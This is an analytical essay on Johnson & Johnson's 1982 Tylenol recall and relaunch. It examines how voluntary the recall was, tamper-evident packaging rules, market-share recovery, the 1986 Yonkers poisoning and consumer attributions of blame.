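# The 1982 Tylenol recall and when withdrawing a product strengthens a firm's reputation

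## The 1982 poisonings and the decision to recall

In late September 1982, seven people in and around Chicago died after swallowing Extra-Strength Tylenol capsules that someone had filled with potassium cyanide. Tylenol was the leading non-prescription painkiller in the United States, made by McNeil Consumer Products, a subsidiary of the health-care company Johnson & Johnson. On 5 October, Johnson & Johnson announced a recall of all Tylenol capsules on sale in the country, about 31 million bottles. Marketing experts predicted the end of the brand, but within a year it led its market again. Lecturers have since presented the episode as a model of corporate ethics and crisis management.

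Reports from the time support parts of the usual account of the Tylenol recall, in which Johnson & Johnson acted at once, alone and on principle, but they contradict much of the rest. People tend to rely on this account when they argue that a firm which withdraws a product promptly, at great cost, ends up with a better reputation than it would otherwise have had. That lesson, if true, matters to anyone with a dangerous product on the market, from a carmaker to a developer whose AI system is already in use.

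### What a recall is, and what Tylenol was worth

In a *recall*, a firm removes a product it has already sold or shipped and gives whoever holds it a refund, a repair or a replacement. A withdrawal is *voluntary* if the firm chooses it before any authority orders it, and *ordered* if a government requires it. The distinction is not always clear, because officials can ask, warn and hint for days before they order anything.

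Johnson & Johnson had a great deal to lose. *The fight to save Tylenol* (Moore, 1982), published in Fortune within two months of the deaths, put Tylenol's share of the $1-billion market for non-prescription pain relievers at 35%. The brand brought in an estimated 7% of the company's worldwide sales but 15 to 20% of its profits. Fortune's *The day poisoned Tylenol killed three people* (2024) gives a consistent figure of 17% of net income for 1981. McNeil's executives were confident that they would have more than half the market by 1986.

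Very little of Tylenol's success rested on the drug itself. Its only active ingredient is acetaminophen, which any drug company can make, and American Home Products and Bristol-Myers were already selling it as Anacin-3 and Datril. McNeil's advantage was its reputation. From 1960 it had courted doctors and pharmacists by presenting Tylenol as the painkiller for people whose stomachs could not take aspirin, and it began to advertise heavily to the public only in the mid-1970s. Economists call the value of future profits that depend on customers trusting a brand *brand-name capital*. A poisoning may reduce that value even though it leaves a factory worth about as much as before.

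The capsules were also the most profitable form of the product. An Extra-Strength capsule from a jar of 100 cost about five and a half cents, a penny more than a tablet containing the same drug. Michael LeConey, who followed the industry for Merrill Lynch, attributed much of the market's recent revenue growth to capsules. Each capsule was two gelatin shells with powder inside, and anyone could pull the shells apart and press them back together.

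### From the first deaths to the national recall

Nearly all the victims took the poisoned capsules on Wednesday 29 September. Mary Kellerman, who was twelve, took Tylenol for a cold that morning at her home in Elk Grove Village, a Chicago suburb, and died within hours. Adam, Stanley and Theresa Janus, members of one family and all in their twenties, also collapsed after taking Tylenol. WTTW's *Who Committed the Tylenol Murders?* credits the discovery of the cause to Helen Jensen, a public health nurse. She found a Tylenol bottle on the Janus family's counter with six capsules missing and, knowing that three people had died, concluded that the capsules had killed them. Some people at the hospital were sceptical at first. The other victims were Mary Reiner, who had given birth about a week earlier, Mary McFarland and Paula Prince.

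By Thursday morning the Cook County medical examiner's office had found the cyanide. Edmund Donoghue, the deputy chief, was in charge while his superior was out of town, and he decided to warn the public. He telephoned McNeil first. The executives asked whether he had to name Tylenol and whether this was a little premature. Donoghue asked them to suggest something better, and they admitted they couldn't. At nine o'clock he named the brand in front of television cameras. The exchange with McNeil comes from the Chicago Tribune's investigation of the case, which Windy City Word reprinted forty years later. It does not fit well with the later picture of a company that wanted everything in the open from the start, though the executives had only just learned of the deaths, from a reporter.

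James Burke, Johnson & Johnson's chairman, put David Collins in charge. Collins, who had been chairman of McNeil for about a month, flew by company helicopter to the McNeil plant at Fort Washington, Pennsylvania, and first asked whether anyone used cyanide on the premises. The managers told him no. Later that day he learned that the quality-assurance laboratory next to the plant used it to test the purity of raw materials, and the public relations department gave the correction to the press the next morning. Moore judged that the company's openness made up for the embarrassment.

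Johnson & Johnson's first recalls were small. Drug makers number their output by lot, a batch made together, and the Kellerman and Janus bottles came from a single lot of a little over 93,000 bottles, which the company recalled. In the early hours of Friday 1 October, a phone call woke Collins after an hour's sleep. The caller told him that the sixth victim's capsules had come from McNeil's other plant, in Round Rock, Texas. His reaction was, "oh Jesus, now I've got two lots to recall instead of one." Investigators later treated the involvement of a second plant as the most important fact in the case. The second lot added 171,000 bottles to the recall.

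The discovery that some of the poisoned bottles came from a Texas factory settled the argument that the tampering happened around Chicago, not during manufacturing. If someone had tipped cyanide into a mixing machine at one plant, a dose small enough to escape the plant's checks would have spread so thinly through the batch that it harmed almost nobody. The capsules would also have gone to shops all over the country, but every death was in or near Chicago. Other samples from the first suspect lot had also turned out normal. Someone inside the plant could still have poisoned finished capsules by hand. But once the bottles were traced to two factories in two states, that person would have needed access to both, and the bottles would have had to reach the same metropolitan area in the same few days. A person with doctored capsules and a car could have planted them in Chicago in an afternoon.

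On Friday evening detectives found Paula Prince dead in her apartment, the seventh victim. Mayor Jane Byrne announced the death at a midnight press conference that television stations carried live across the country, and on Saturday morning she banned the sale and distribution of Tylenol in the city. Collins and his colleagues objected. They said they could support pulling the Extra-Strength capsules, but Byrne's order also covered the tablets and Tylenol 3, a prescription version that hospitals used heavily. Byrne heard them out and refused. According to the Chicago History Museum, the city removed all Tylenol products from local groceries and pharmacies within 48 hours and sent them to laboratories for testing. Police went door to door collecting bottles.

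Cyanide had still not been found outside Illinois. Past Daily's *October 3, 1982* summarises ABC Radio's news for that Sunday, which reported that laboratories in California, Arizona, New Mexico, Oklahoma and Texas had tested thousands of capsules and found nothing. It also reported that television advertisements for Extra-Strength Tylenol were coming off the air nationally.

Burke went to Washington on Monday 4 October to meet the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that regulates medicines. By his own account, he had begun to argue for a recall of all Extra-Strength capsules, and both agencies advised him against acting hastily. The FBI worried that a recall would show the poisoner he could bring a major corporation to its knees. FDA officials thought a national recall might cause the public more anxiety than it relieved.

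On Tuesday, reports emerged that a man in California had fallen ill after taking Tylenol capsules containing strychnine, a different poison, almost certainly added by an imitator. The FDA now agreed with Burke, and Johnson & Johnson recalled all Tylenol capsules, with a retail value of over $100 million. Ultimate70s' *Tuesday October 5, 1982* (1982), a digest of that day's New York Times, also places the reports from California before the recall and a halt in production. The company sent 450,000 notices to health professionals, hospitals and customers, and offered tablets in exchange for capsules. A letter demanding $1 million to stop the killing reached Johnson & Johnson on Wednesday, too late to have influenced the recall.

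### How voluntary the recall was

A 2007 Fortune feature, excerpted in Ferpi's *Fortune lauds Tylenol PR* (2007), called Burke's response "the gold standard in crisis control". It said Burke could have waited out the crisis or "simply reacted to the regional problem", but instead went on the offensive by recalling 31 million bottles.

But for five days Johnson & Johnson largely reacted to the regional problem. Donoghue named Tylenol on 30 September and the national recall came on 5 October. In between, the company withdrew two lots, about 264,000 bottles, which is less than 1% of what it eventually took back. Other people removed everything else that left the shelves in that time. Byrne had Tylenol cleared from shops in Chicago. Ty Fahner, the Illinois attorney general, who led the investigation, told people to throw their Tylenol away or bag it up and not use it, and other state officials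 said much the same. Shops also acted, and the picture that illustrates Moore's article shows a clerk emptying a Tylenol shelf in a New York City pharmacy on 30 September. Fahner remembers that Burke called early in the investigation to ask how he could help, and that he told Burke to pull everything off the shelf. Burke took a few days to agree.

The recall was also narrower than people tend to remember. Johnson & Johnson withdrew its Tylenol capsules, which made up 35 to 40% of the Tylenol line, but kept the tablets on sale. The Caucus Blog (2019) wrongly reports that the company recalled "every bottle of Tylenol in the nation". Byrne's order, which the company opposed, was stricter than the recall.

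It is harder to settle whether the FDA was holding Burke back or pushing him towards a recall. Moore wrote that the agency advised against one on Monday and came round on Tuesday. The Tribune's reporters, in the investigation that Windy City Word reprinted, wrote that the FDA was pushing for a national recall of Extra-Strength capsules while the company's executives were still debating what to do. The two accounts can't both be right about Monday. Moore wrote closer to the events, and officials who had just read his account in a national magazine could have contradicted it. But he relied on Burke for what the agencies had told Burke, who had an obvious interest in appearing bold. The Tribune's version has no named witness. Moore's account gets some support from Bill Grigg, then an FDA spokesman, who recalled that the agency took about 5,000 calls in a couple of days, many from people who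 had only Tylenol in the medicine cabinet, and that he went on television on 1 October in part to calm them. An agency trying to calm the public could well have feared that a national recall would make the panic worse. In both accounts, the FDA favoured a recall by 5 October.

The national recall was voluntary in that no authority had ordered it, but inside Chicago withdrawal was compulsory because the mayor had already ordered it. Even elsewhere, the company was under pressure to act. The state attorney general had asked for a recall, Chicago had imposed something harsher, and by the last day the FDA agreed. Burke did choose the scale of the recall, since the evidence as of Monday pointed to a handful of bottles in one metropolitan area. A manager who wanted to stop at Illinois could have cited the FBI and, if Burke's account is right, the FDA in his defence.

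Clearing the shelves in Oregon or Florida probably did little to protect people from the original poisoner. Testing eventually turned up eight poisoned bottles, the five that killed people and three more. Two of those three came from a Dominick's on Chicago's North Side and Frank's Finer Foods in suburban Wheaton, and local measures might well have caught both. A judge's wife had handed the Wheaton bottle in to her local police. The wider recall may have done more against imitators, because after California the danger was no longer confined to one place or one person, and pull-apart capsules in unsealed bottles were easy to tamper with anywhere. The recall also had a commercial purpose. District Judge Barry (1986), in *McNeilab, Inc. v. North River Ins. Co*, wrote that the company aimed to protect the public, dissipate fear, and empty the shelves so that Johnson & Johnson could quickly sell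 a product people would trust.

### Burke's reasons and the Credo

Burke's explanation to Moore was mostly practical. He and his colleagues saw the poisonings as both a major public health problem and a major threat to the company. Johnson & Johnson put its own name on only a few products, such as Band-Aids and baby goods, and before the poisonings hardly any consumers knew that it owned Tylenol. Now they were learning this from the news. Burke described his dilemma as how to protect the name without provoking the killer into attacking other Johnson & Johnson products.

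He also stressed size. "If Tylenol had been a separate company, the decisions would have been much tougher," he said, adding that it had been hard to persuade McNeil's own people that the parent did not care what the problem cost to fix. The figures support his point. Johnson & Johnson estimated the cost of the recall at $100 million before tax, most of it for buying bottles back and shipping them to disposal points. That was under 2% of the group's $5.4 billion in yearly sales, but about a quarter of Tylenol's own, which at 7% of the group's total would have been near $380 million. An independent McNeil would have had to pay it just as its remaining revenue collapsed. It might still have recalled the capsules, but it would have risked the firm's survival by doing so.

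Johnson & Johnson also paid for the recall with its own money. It had dropped its recall insurance because the premiums were prohibitive, and its insurance department had told the board in its annual reports that the company had no such cover. Johnson & Johnson ran the whole operation between 30 September and 7 October without consulting its insurers. McNeil's lawyers later sued those insurers for the cost under a general liability policy. Judge Barry ruled against them, remarking that Johnson & Johnson claimed to have spent $100 million reducing a liability it had denied from the first day. The suit hurts the company's reputation for selflessness. But the ruling also establishes that nobody there expected reimbursement when the company decided on the recall, which matters more for judging the cost it expected to bear.

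In the best-known version of the story, Burke only had to read Johnson & Johnson's Credo to know what to do. The Credo is a mission statement that puts the people the company serves ahead of profit.

There is little evidence that Johnson & Johnson's Credo guided the decision to recall. Moore, writing within weeks of the events, quotes Burke, Collins and McNeil's president, Joseph Chiesa, at length about the reasons for their actions but never mentions the Credo. Collins later told the Tribune that the executives in Burke's office on the first morning had no idea what to do. The Tribune's account mentions the Credo only in connection with the marketing campaign for the relaunch, when Burke and others gave interviews about corporate responsibility and drew attention to how much the recall had cost.

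The Credo may still have played a part. A manager can absorb a company's values over thirty years and act on them without citing the text, as Burke may have done when he overruled subordinates worried about cost. But a rule to put customers first did not settle whether to recall Tylenol nationally. The FDA's reported objection on Monday also put customers first, since a national recall might frighten more people than it protected, including some with no other painkiller in the house. The same Credo was in force on 1 October, when the company thought recalling two lots was enough, and in November, when it decided to go back to selling capsules. In February 1986 a 23-year-old woman, Diane Elsroth, died in Yonkers, New York, after taking a poisoned Tylenol capsule from a sealed bottle. Johnson & Johnson then gave up pull-apart capsules, and Burke said he wished the company had never gone back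 to them. At most, the Credo made a large recall easier to approve and explain, while the timing owes more to what happened in California.

### Later challenges to the company's account

Johnson & Johnson's reputation survived in part because almost everyone accepted that the poisoning had happened outside its plants. Officials accepted this very early. Grigg dismissed the possibility of tampering at the factories on national television on 1 October, but nobody from the Illinois task force visited a McNeil plant until 5 October, the day of the recall. Michael Schaffer, the county's chief toxicologist, spent that morning at Fort Washington and ruled the plant out on the ground that nobody touched the product during automated mixing and packaging. He also found that McNeil kept potassium cyanide in three unlocked laboratories, to which more than 1,000 people had access.

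Critics have questioned that haste and the company's role in the inquiry. Lawyers working for Johnson & Johnson were collecting facts in Chicago before the police had them, and one detective worried that they might be destroying fingerprints. The company itself tested more than 10 million returned capsules and then burned them. Michelle Rosen, the daughter of Mary Reiner, has long objected to this. She worked with Scott Bartz on *The Tylenol Mafia* (2012), which argues that the authorities were too quick to rule out tampering in the warehouses and repackaging firms between factory and shop.

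Most of this has been answered, most fully in Windy City Word. FDA chemists found different patterns of trace elements in the plant's cyanide and in the capsules. Investigators traced the lots through the distribution chain and found no point at which they had been in the same place at the same time. That made it very unlikely that a poisoner upstream could have had the bottles reach different shops within the same 30 hours or so. Collins said that task force members had monitored the testing from start to finish and had permitted the burning of the capsules, which was meant to keep them off the black market. James Zagel, then head of the state police, testified in 1983 that he had approved of letting the company do the testing.

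Michael Demetrio, whose firm represented two of the victims' families against Johnson & Johnson, agreed with the police after nine years of work that the tampering had happened in the shops. He is the most persuasive witness on this point because a poisoning inside the company's own plants would have made his firm's case far easier. Lawyers at the firm timed themselves emptying and refilling capsules, and most needed about 30 seconds.

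*Cold Case: The Tylenol Murders*, a three-part Netflix series, revived the factory theory in May 2025. Waxman's Time article, *Netflix’s Tylenol Murders Doc Dives Into a Chilling Unsolved Crime*, describes the two main pieces of evidence for it, which are the cyanide at the facilities the bottles came from and the 1986 Yonkers death, in which the bottle had safety seals. Ari Pines, one of the directors, said they did not want to blame Johnson & Johnson but thought an inquiry should examine everyone involved, including big companies. The company has repeatedly denied that the capsules were already poisoned when they left its plants, and it did not give the filmmakers an interview.

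The trace-element result largely answers the argument from the cyanide. The Yonkers case is more interesting because nobody noticed a broken seal, which would have pointed to tampering in the shop. But the police there found that they could remove and replace the seals undetectably with a soldering iron, so a seal that looks intact is weak evidence of where the tampering took place. The FBI's analysis at one point was that the killer had got in through the bottom of the bottle. The police and the FBI concluded that someone had placed the capsules after the bottles reached the shelves, though the police did not entirely exclude the production line.

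No one has identified the poisoner. James Lewis, who wrote the $1 million letter, went to prison for extortion and remained the chief suspect until his death in 2023. According to WTTW, DNA from the bottles did not match his, and prosecutors never had physical evidence to charge him with murder. The latest lead came on 23 September 2026, when police in Boise, Idaho, identified a man who had died of cyanide poisoning in a church there in 1982. CBS News' *Boise's "Unknown Wanderer" is identified after 43 years* (2026) reported a possible link to the Chicago murders, but according to KSBY's *Man investigated for possible ties to Tylenol murders identified after 44 years* (2026), investigators have looked into it and have not established a clear connection.

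## How Tylenol returned to the shelves and regained its share

Johnson & Johnson had to bring Tylenol back while the poisoner was still free. Moore pointed out at the time that an arrest would have eased some of the fear of the brand. Without one, the company had to work on what it controlled, mainly the package, the price and what doctors and pharmacists told their patients. Sales of Tylenol products had fallen 80% at first, and analysts expected the non-prescription line to lose 70% of the $100 million or more it would normally have sold in the last quarter of 1982.

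### Tablets, quiet advertising and the old name

In October the company advertised that customers could exchange their capsules for tablets. The exchange removed capsules that might be unsafe from people's homes and kept people taking Tylenol until McNeil had a safer package. Tablets were a good temporary substitute because nobody could pull one apart and refill it. But half of the Tylenol users in the company's first surveys said they were unlikely to buy the tablets either. Those who switched to tablets permanently would also pay nearly a fifth less per dose, so the exchange could reduce the brand's income even if it kept customers.

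McNeil's television commercials had begun to come off the air in the first weekend. The company replaced them with notices, similar in tone to public-service announcements, in which it vowed to regain customers' trust. "There's no way we can come riding in on elephants," Collins said. News reports were linking Tylenol with death several times a day, and a cheerful headache commercial would have made that worse.

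The company found it hard to judge when to bring the capsules back. If they returned while people were still frightened, they would not sell, and if the company waited too long, rivals would take their place. Joseph Chiesa, McNeil's president, complained that surveys measured attitudes and not behaviour. He thought the company would learn what customers wanted only by putting the product back on sale.

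Most outside marketing experts expected the Tylenol name to disappear. Jerry Della Femina, who ran an ad agency, told the New York Times that nobody would see it in any form within a year. He said he would hire anyone who could solve the problem to turn his water cooler into a wine cooler. Tylenol's agency sent him a water cooler full of wine in 1983, according to Retail Brew's *Total recall*.

Burke had ruled out a new name from the start. Behof (1982) quoted him in the Chicago Sun-Times as calling the idea "misleading". A new name would also have been bad for business, because McNeil's capsules would have become one more acetaminophen product, without two decades of doctors' recommendations behind them. Wayne Nelson, who had run McNeil before Collins, told Moore that Tylenol would still lead the market if it recovered only half its customers. Half of its old share was about 17%, so the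 rest of the market was evidently very fragmented.

The company's surveys also favoured keeping the name, but only among people who already used the product. Burke told reporters that 75% of regular Tylenol customers would buy it in a tamper-resistant container, while 80% of people who were not regular users showed little interest in ever trying it. He had good reason to publicise the first figure, which seems to conflict with a poll that TIME's *Tylenol's Miracle Comeback* (1983) mentions, in which most Tylenol users said they would probably never go back to the capsules. The results may differ because the company asked about a new container that nobody had yet seen. Johnson & Johnson gave up on winning new customers for a year or two and aimed the relaunch at former customers.

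### Three seals and a federal rule

Burke presented the new package on 11 November 1982, by closed-circuit television, to reporters in 29 cities. It was Veterans Day, a slow news day and so a good one for coverage, as Citeline's *McNeil Tylenol Caplet and Tablet Production Is Running Triple Time* observed when the company chose another public holiday for a similar announcement in 1986. To reach the capsules, a buyer now had to rip open the glued flaps of the box, tear a tight plastic seal off the cap and neck of the bottle, and break a foil seal under the cap. The seals were meant to show whether someone had already opened the bottle, and the box and a bright yellow label on the bottle carried a warning against using the capsules if the seals were broken.

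Behof reported that the new packaging cost an estimated 2.4 cents a package and that Burke promised not to raise the price to cover it. A Tylenol (1982) advertisement for the children's line showed the glued carton and sealed bottle above the slogan "We worked hard to gain your trust".

Johnson & Johnson could not have sold capsules in the old package for much longer, because governments had begun to require seals of some kind. In early October, Cook County, which includes Chicago, approved an ordinance requiring sealed containers for all non-prescription drugs sold there. On 5 November, six days before Burke's announcement, the FDA issued a national rule that overrode the local ones. The pharmaceutical industry backed the national rule, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US revises package rules for over-the-counter drugs* (1982).

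*An Economic Study of the New Tamper-Resistant Packaging Regulation*, a master's thesis by Hamm (1983) at Michigan State University, describes the rule's terms. A package had to have an indicator or barrier that would show buyers visible evidence of tampering if it was broken or missing, and a statement on the label had to point it out. Makers of capsules and liquids had to comply by 7 February 1983, and makers of tablets by 5 May. From 6 February 1984, shops could not sell unsealed stock. The FDA staggered the dates because a single early deadline would have had every drug company bidding for the same sealing machines. It specified no test of how well a seal worked, although child-resistant caps had to pass such a test.

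Johnson & Johnson sealed Tylenol packages with three barriers where the FDA required one. The new bottles began to reach shops about ten weeks after the recall, some two months before the FDA's deadline for capsules. Tylenol's rivals then had to seal their packages too. This probably helped Tylenol, because customers who went back to it were no longer choosing the one brand that needed special packaging, and competitors could not undercut it by leaving the seals off.

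Estimates of what the rule cost the industry differ widely. The FDA counted about 2 billion packages a year, of which 10 to 30% already had a seal. It expected the rule to cost one or two cents per package, or $20 million to $40 million a year. Three years later, The Christian Science Monitor's *Jitters in drug industry over new Tylenol case may be short lived* put the industry's spending on new equipment and packaging processes at $500 million to $1 billion. The FDA had expected new machinery to add little to the average cost of a package, which may explain much of the gap. Hamm, who surveyed drug makers and packaging suppliers, found that the makers' costs per package had risen considerably less than the prices their customers paid.

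### Coupons and a million sales calls

The company also had to persuade people to buy the newly sealed bottles. Burke offered to replace any Tylenol capsules that customers had thrown away, with no proof of purchase, and from 21 November the company distributed coupons worth $2.50 towards any Tylenol product. TIME put the number of coupons at 80 million. Each covered almost half the price Moore gives for a jar of 100 Extra-Strength capsules. The coupons made a first purchase nearly free, and someone who had taken the new capsules without harm would find it easier to buy them again.

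The coupons had a face value of $200 million, but Burke expected them and the free replacements to cost $30 million to $40 million in total. If he already planned to issue 80 million coupons, he expected customers to redeem no more than one in five.

Doctors and pharmacists had built the brand in the 1960s, so the company went back to them. At the end of October, Burke brought together 2,259 salespeople from all of Johnson & Johnson's American subsidiaries and asked them to persuade doctors and pharmacists to recommend Tylenol tablets. They had made a million visits by the end of the year, according to TIME, which is about ten per person each working day. Most of the public never saw this part of the campaign, but frightened customers were likely to ask a pharmacist whether Tylenol was safe, and the company wanted pharmacists to reassure them.

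The testimonial commercials came last. In one of them, a woman said she had first taken Tylenol in hospital after her son Christopher was born, and that it had become one of the things her family could count on. The commercial associated Tylenol with a hospital birth, after news coverage had associated it with seven deaths. Many regular users had also first taken Tylenol in hospital, and the commercial reminded them of that. One Wall Street observer told TIME, sourly, that the managers had cast themselves as self-sacrificing servants of the people and persuaded customers that they owed the company their help.

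In Chicago, Byrne's ban on all Tylenol products was still in force in mid-November. Collins planned to show her the new packages and ask her to lift it. Burke conceded that it was harder for people to return to the product when the poisoning had happened so close to home.

### How much of the market came back

Rivals had several weeks with little competition from Tylenol. American Home Products added a third shift at both its Anacin-3 plants to run them round the clock. Bristol-Myers said only that demand for Datril was up considerably and that it was looking into new packaging. After a short truce, both companies ran campaigns about safety and reported gaining some ground, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tylenol Maker Faces Difficult Task to Rescue Product*. Nelson complained that Anacin-3's commercial, which likened the drug to Tylenol, implied that Anacin had not been involved in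 any deaths. Burke did not think competitors were being unfair. By the autumn of 1983, Tylenol faced stiffer competition than before the poisonings, from Panadol as well as Anacin-3 and Datril.

Moore and TIME both give Tylenol's share before the poisonings as 35%, while Behof gives an estimated 37%, which Retail Brew repeats. The 35% figure is better supported, because Moore spoke at length with the executives who ran the brand and TIME used the figure again in 1986. TIME's October 1983 statement that Tylenol had regained more than 80% of its old share is also consistent only with a starting share of 35%.

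Some later accounts put Tylenol's lowest market share at 8%, but TIME reported 7% within about a year of the deaths, which fits the early 80% fall in sales from a share of 35%. The only source for the end of 1982 is a weak one, an account by the public relations firm Communique PR that puts the brand back at 24% by December. That would be a remarkable rise within weeks of the relaunch, when many shops were still waiting for the new bottles, and the coupons may have inflated it.

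TIME's *A Hard Decision to Swallow*, written just after the second poisoning in 1986, gives Tylenol's share as 34% during 1985. The Pink Sheet, a drug-industry newsletter, reported the average share for 1988 from Johnson & Johnson's annual meeting.

| Date | Tylenol's share of US non-prescription pain relievers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Before the poisonings, 1982 | 35% (or 37%) | Moore, TIME (or Behof) |
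| Low point after the deaths | 7% | TIME |
| December 1982 | 24% (weak source) | Communique PR |
| October 1983 | nearly 29% | TIME |
| 1985 | 34% | TIME |
| 1988 | 32% | Pink Sheet |

After a year, Tylenol had won back 22 of the 28 percentage points of market share it lost, which brought it to 29%, compared with 35% before the crisis. Retail Brew rounds the one-year figure up to 30%, but by either figure, accounts that say the brand fully recovered within a year are wrong. The remaining six points were worth about $70 million a year in a $1.2 billion market, and Tylenol took roughly two more years to win most of them back.

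Even the 34% share in 1985 slightly overstates the recovery, because McNeil's executives had been expecting a majority share by 1986. Their forecast may have been too optimistic, as companies' forecasts for their own best product usually are. But Tylenol's share had been rising fast, and the fairest comparison is with the share it would have reached without the poisonings, which nobody can know. The brand's estimated 1985 sales of $525 million were about what Moore's sources had expected for 1983, which suggests a delay of roughly two years.

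### What the recall and relaunch cost

The recall cost Johnson & Johnson $100 million before tax and $50 million after the tax deduction, figures sometimes mistaken for competing estimates. The company charged the whole $50 million against its third-quarter profits, which fell to 51 cents a share from 78 cents a year earlier. Behof wrote that the charge covered 22 million bottles, not the 31 million usually cited. The smaller number may be how many had been returned by November.

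The relaunch probably cost at least as much as the recall. TIME estimated in 1986 that the recall and promotion together cost $300 million, but gave no breakdown. The Los Angeles Times put the public relations campaign alone at more than $100 million, which would bring the total to a little over $200 million. Both figures are far above the $30 million to $40 million that Burke had expected for coupons and replacements, though his figure excluded advertising and the sales force.

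Tylenol lost more in sales than the recall cost. At 29% of a $1.2-billion market, it was selling at a rate of about $350 million a year in October 1983, when the company had hoped for around $500 million. Sales earlier in the year were presumably lower. The poisonings would have caused most of that shortfall even without a recall, because customers had stopped buying before the company withdrew anything nationally. If a smaller recall had left people afraid for longer, Tylenol would have lost more, so by these figures the $100 million recall did not need to prevent very much lost business to pay for itself.

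### The second poisoning

The new package did not prevent another fatal poisoning. Diane Elsroth died on 8 February 1986 after taking two capsules from a triple-sealed bottle bought in Bronxville, a suburb of New York. Five days later investigators found cyanide in a second bottle, from another Bronxville shop a few blocks away.

Burke did not call for a national recall at first. Pink Sheet quoted him as saying "there really isn't any great value to a national recall", partly because the company did not know how to improve on the package it had created. As in 1982, others acted before the company did. A&P removed Tylenol from 1,000 shops in 25 states, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New Tylenol fatality case finds Johnson & Johnson better able to regain stride*, and chains such as Walgreen did the same. After the second bottle was found, a national alert halted sales of the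 capsules.

On 17 February Burke announced that Johnson & Johnson would stop making non-prescription drugs in capsule form. The decision covered its sinus and menstrual-pain remedies as well as Tylenol, and NZPA-AP's *Pain-killer sales stopped* reported that it applied in the United States and 14 other countries. Elsroth's mother called the decision "three years too late".

She had a point, because in November 1982 the company knew that anyone could refill a capsule and relied on the seals to reveal tampering. It also had a commercial incentive to keep capsules, which were Tylenol's most profitable form. But most other manufacturers made the same judgment, keeping their capsules even after Elsroth's death. Capsules were worth $70 million to $100 million a year to each of the major competitors.

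TIME's *The Great Capsule Controversy* reported that two people in Auburn, Washington, died in June 1986 after taking poisoned Excedrin capsules. Bristol-Myers, which made them, then left the capsule business too. The FDA's *Tamper-Evident Packaging Requirements for Over-The-Counter Human Drug Products* (1994) counted three deaths from poisoned capsules in 1986 and noted that every known death from a poisoned non-prescription drug had involved capsules.

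The FDA still declined to ban capsules. Officials thought that a ban would give people false confidence in other kinds of pills, and that some medicines worked best in capsules. Instead, the agency tightened its packaging rule, requiring two protective features for capsules from 1990. In 1991 two more people died from poisoned Sudafed capsules, even though the package met the standard and showed conspicuous signs of tampering. The FDA's *Tamper-Evident Packaging Requirements for Over-the-Counter Human Drug Products* (1998) required a seal on the capsule itself. It also changed the official term from "tamper-resistant" to "tamper-evident", since a seal protects only buyers who look at it.

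The second withdrawal was easier for Tylenol than the first because a replacement already existed. In 1983 the company had introduced the caplet, a solid tablet shaped like a capsule. By early 1986 caplets made up about 15% of Tylenol's sales and capsules about 30%. McNeil ran its plants on triple shifts to fill the gaps on the shelves before retailers gave the space to other brands. It also credited shops for returned capsules and paid them a handling fee. The drugstore chain Eckerd doubled its stock of Tylenol tablets and caplets, but the grocery chain Giant put up notices that McNeil had not made Giant's own-label painkillers.

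Johnson & Johnson first estimated that giving up capsules would cost up to $150 million. It took a charge of $85 million after tax in the first quarter of 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tylenol Scare Cited as J&J Reports Loss* (1986). In April its president, David Clare, told shareholders that Tylenol's sales appeared to have nearly recovered and that customers had come back much faster than in 1982. He thought this might be because the company had issued coupons within four or five weeks, half the time it took in 1982.

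Clare was speaking for the company and gave no share figure. Tylenol also had some help that year because the government had ordered aspirin makers to warn that their product could cause Reye's syndrome, a potentially fatal illness, in children with flu or chicken pox. Industry observers expected the warning to push buyers towards non-aspirin brands. But later figures support Clare's claim. Tylenol's share averaged 32% in 1988, slightly below its 1987 high and 13 points ahead of its nearest competitor, American Home Products. Johnson & Johnson's new chairman, Ralph Larsen, attributed the decline to competition from ibuprofen, a newer painkiller.

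## Blame and why consumers came back

Customers returned to Tylenol after both poisonings. A common explanation is that they never blamed Johnson & Johnson, because an outsider had put the cyanide in the capsules. In the company's surveys, few users blamed it, but most still planned to avoid the capsules.

### How people assign blame

Psychologists call the way people explain events *attribution*. People look hardest for a cause when an event is both bad and unexpected. After a product has hurt someone, they tend to ask whether the cause lay inside the firm, whether the firm could have prevented it, and whether it will happen again. They get angry, buy less and complain to others if they decide that the firm caused the harm and could have prevented it, but they are more likely to feel sympathy if they decide that it could not have.

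Timothy Coombs, who studies how organisations communicate in a crisis, sorted crises into three groups by how much people blame the organisation. People barely blame an organisation that is itself a victim, as in natural disasters, workplace violence, false rumours and product tampering. They blame it a little for accidents, such as a technical fault that makes a product dangerous, and heavily for crises it could have prevented, including those due to human error or misconduct. The more they blame it, the more its reputation suffers.

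Coombs adds that a firm's record can make a crisis worse. If a firm has had a similar crisis before, or has treated people badly, the public will judge tampering about as harshly as an accident, and an accident about as harshly as preventable harm.

The 1982 Tylenol poisonings were plainly a case of tampering, so on Coombs's theory the threat to the company's reputation was mild. The 1986 poisoning should have been more dangerous, because the company had already been through one such crisis and had kept selling capsules. Burke again presented the company as a victim, calling both cases "terrorism pure and simple", according to the Los Angeles Times. A public relations executive told the paper that he did not expect the public to blame the company. Customers then came back faster than in 1982, although the theory implies they should have been slower to return. The comparison is rough, since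 in 1986 the company already had caplets to sell and issued its coupons sooner. But it suggests that having a safe substitute on sale can matter more than having no earlier crisis.

### What Tylenol users said in 1982

Soon after the recall, Burke asked Young & Rubicam, Johnson & Johnson's oldest advertising agency, to poll consumers. Moore reported that in the first results, 94% of the consumers surveyed knew Tylenol was involved in the poisonings, and 87% of Tylenol users said they realised the maker was not responsible. Yet 61% said they were unlikely to buy Extra-Strength capsules in future, and 50% said the same about the tablets.

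Blame can't explain most of that reluctance. If the percentages describe the same group of users, as Moore's account implies, then even if all of the 13% who did not clear the company rejected the capsules, another 48% of users cleared the company but still rejected its capsules. That is more than half of the people who thought it blameless. For the tablets, the same calculation gives at least 37% of users.

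McNeil lost customers even though it was not to blame for the poisonings, because its capsules might still be dangerous. The poisoner was an outsider who was still free, so the company could not promise that there would be no more deaths. Even people who considered it entirely innocent had good reason to buy something else. If a faulty machine had contaminated the capsules, McNeil would have deserved more blame, but it could have repaired the machine and said so. Sealed packaging gave customers a reason to come back that an apology could not have given.

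The rejection of the tablets is harder to explain in this way, since they did not share the capsules' weakness. Moore thought that people had come to fear the name itself. Some may not have known how the poisoner had worked, or may have seen no point in finding out when another brand was on the same shelf. Maloney (1999), an economist at Clemson University, concedes in a set of notes titled *Brand Names* that nobody knows why consumers were reluctant to buy Tylenol, or whether they saw the tampering as a lapse in the company's quality. The surveys don't settle that either, since a customer could think that McNeil had done nothing wrong and still regard an unsealed bottle as an inferior product.

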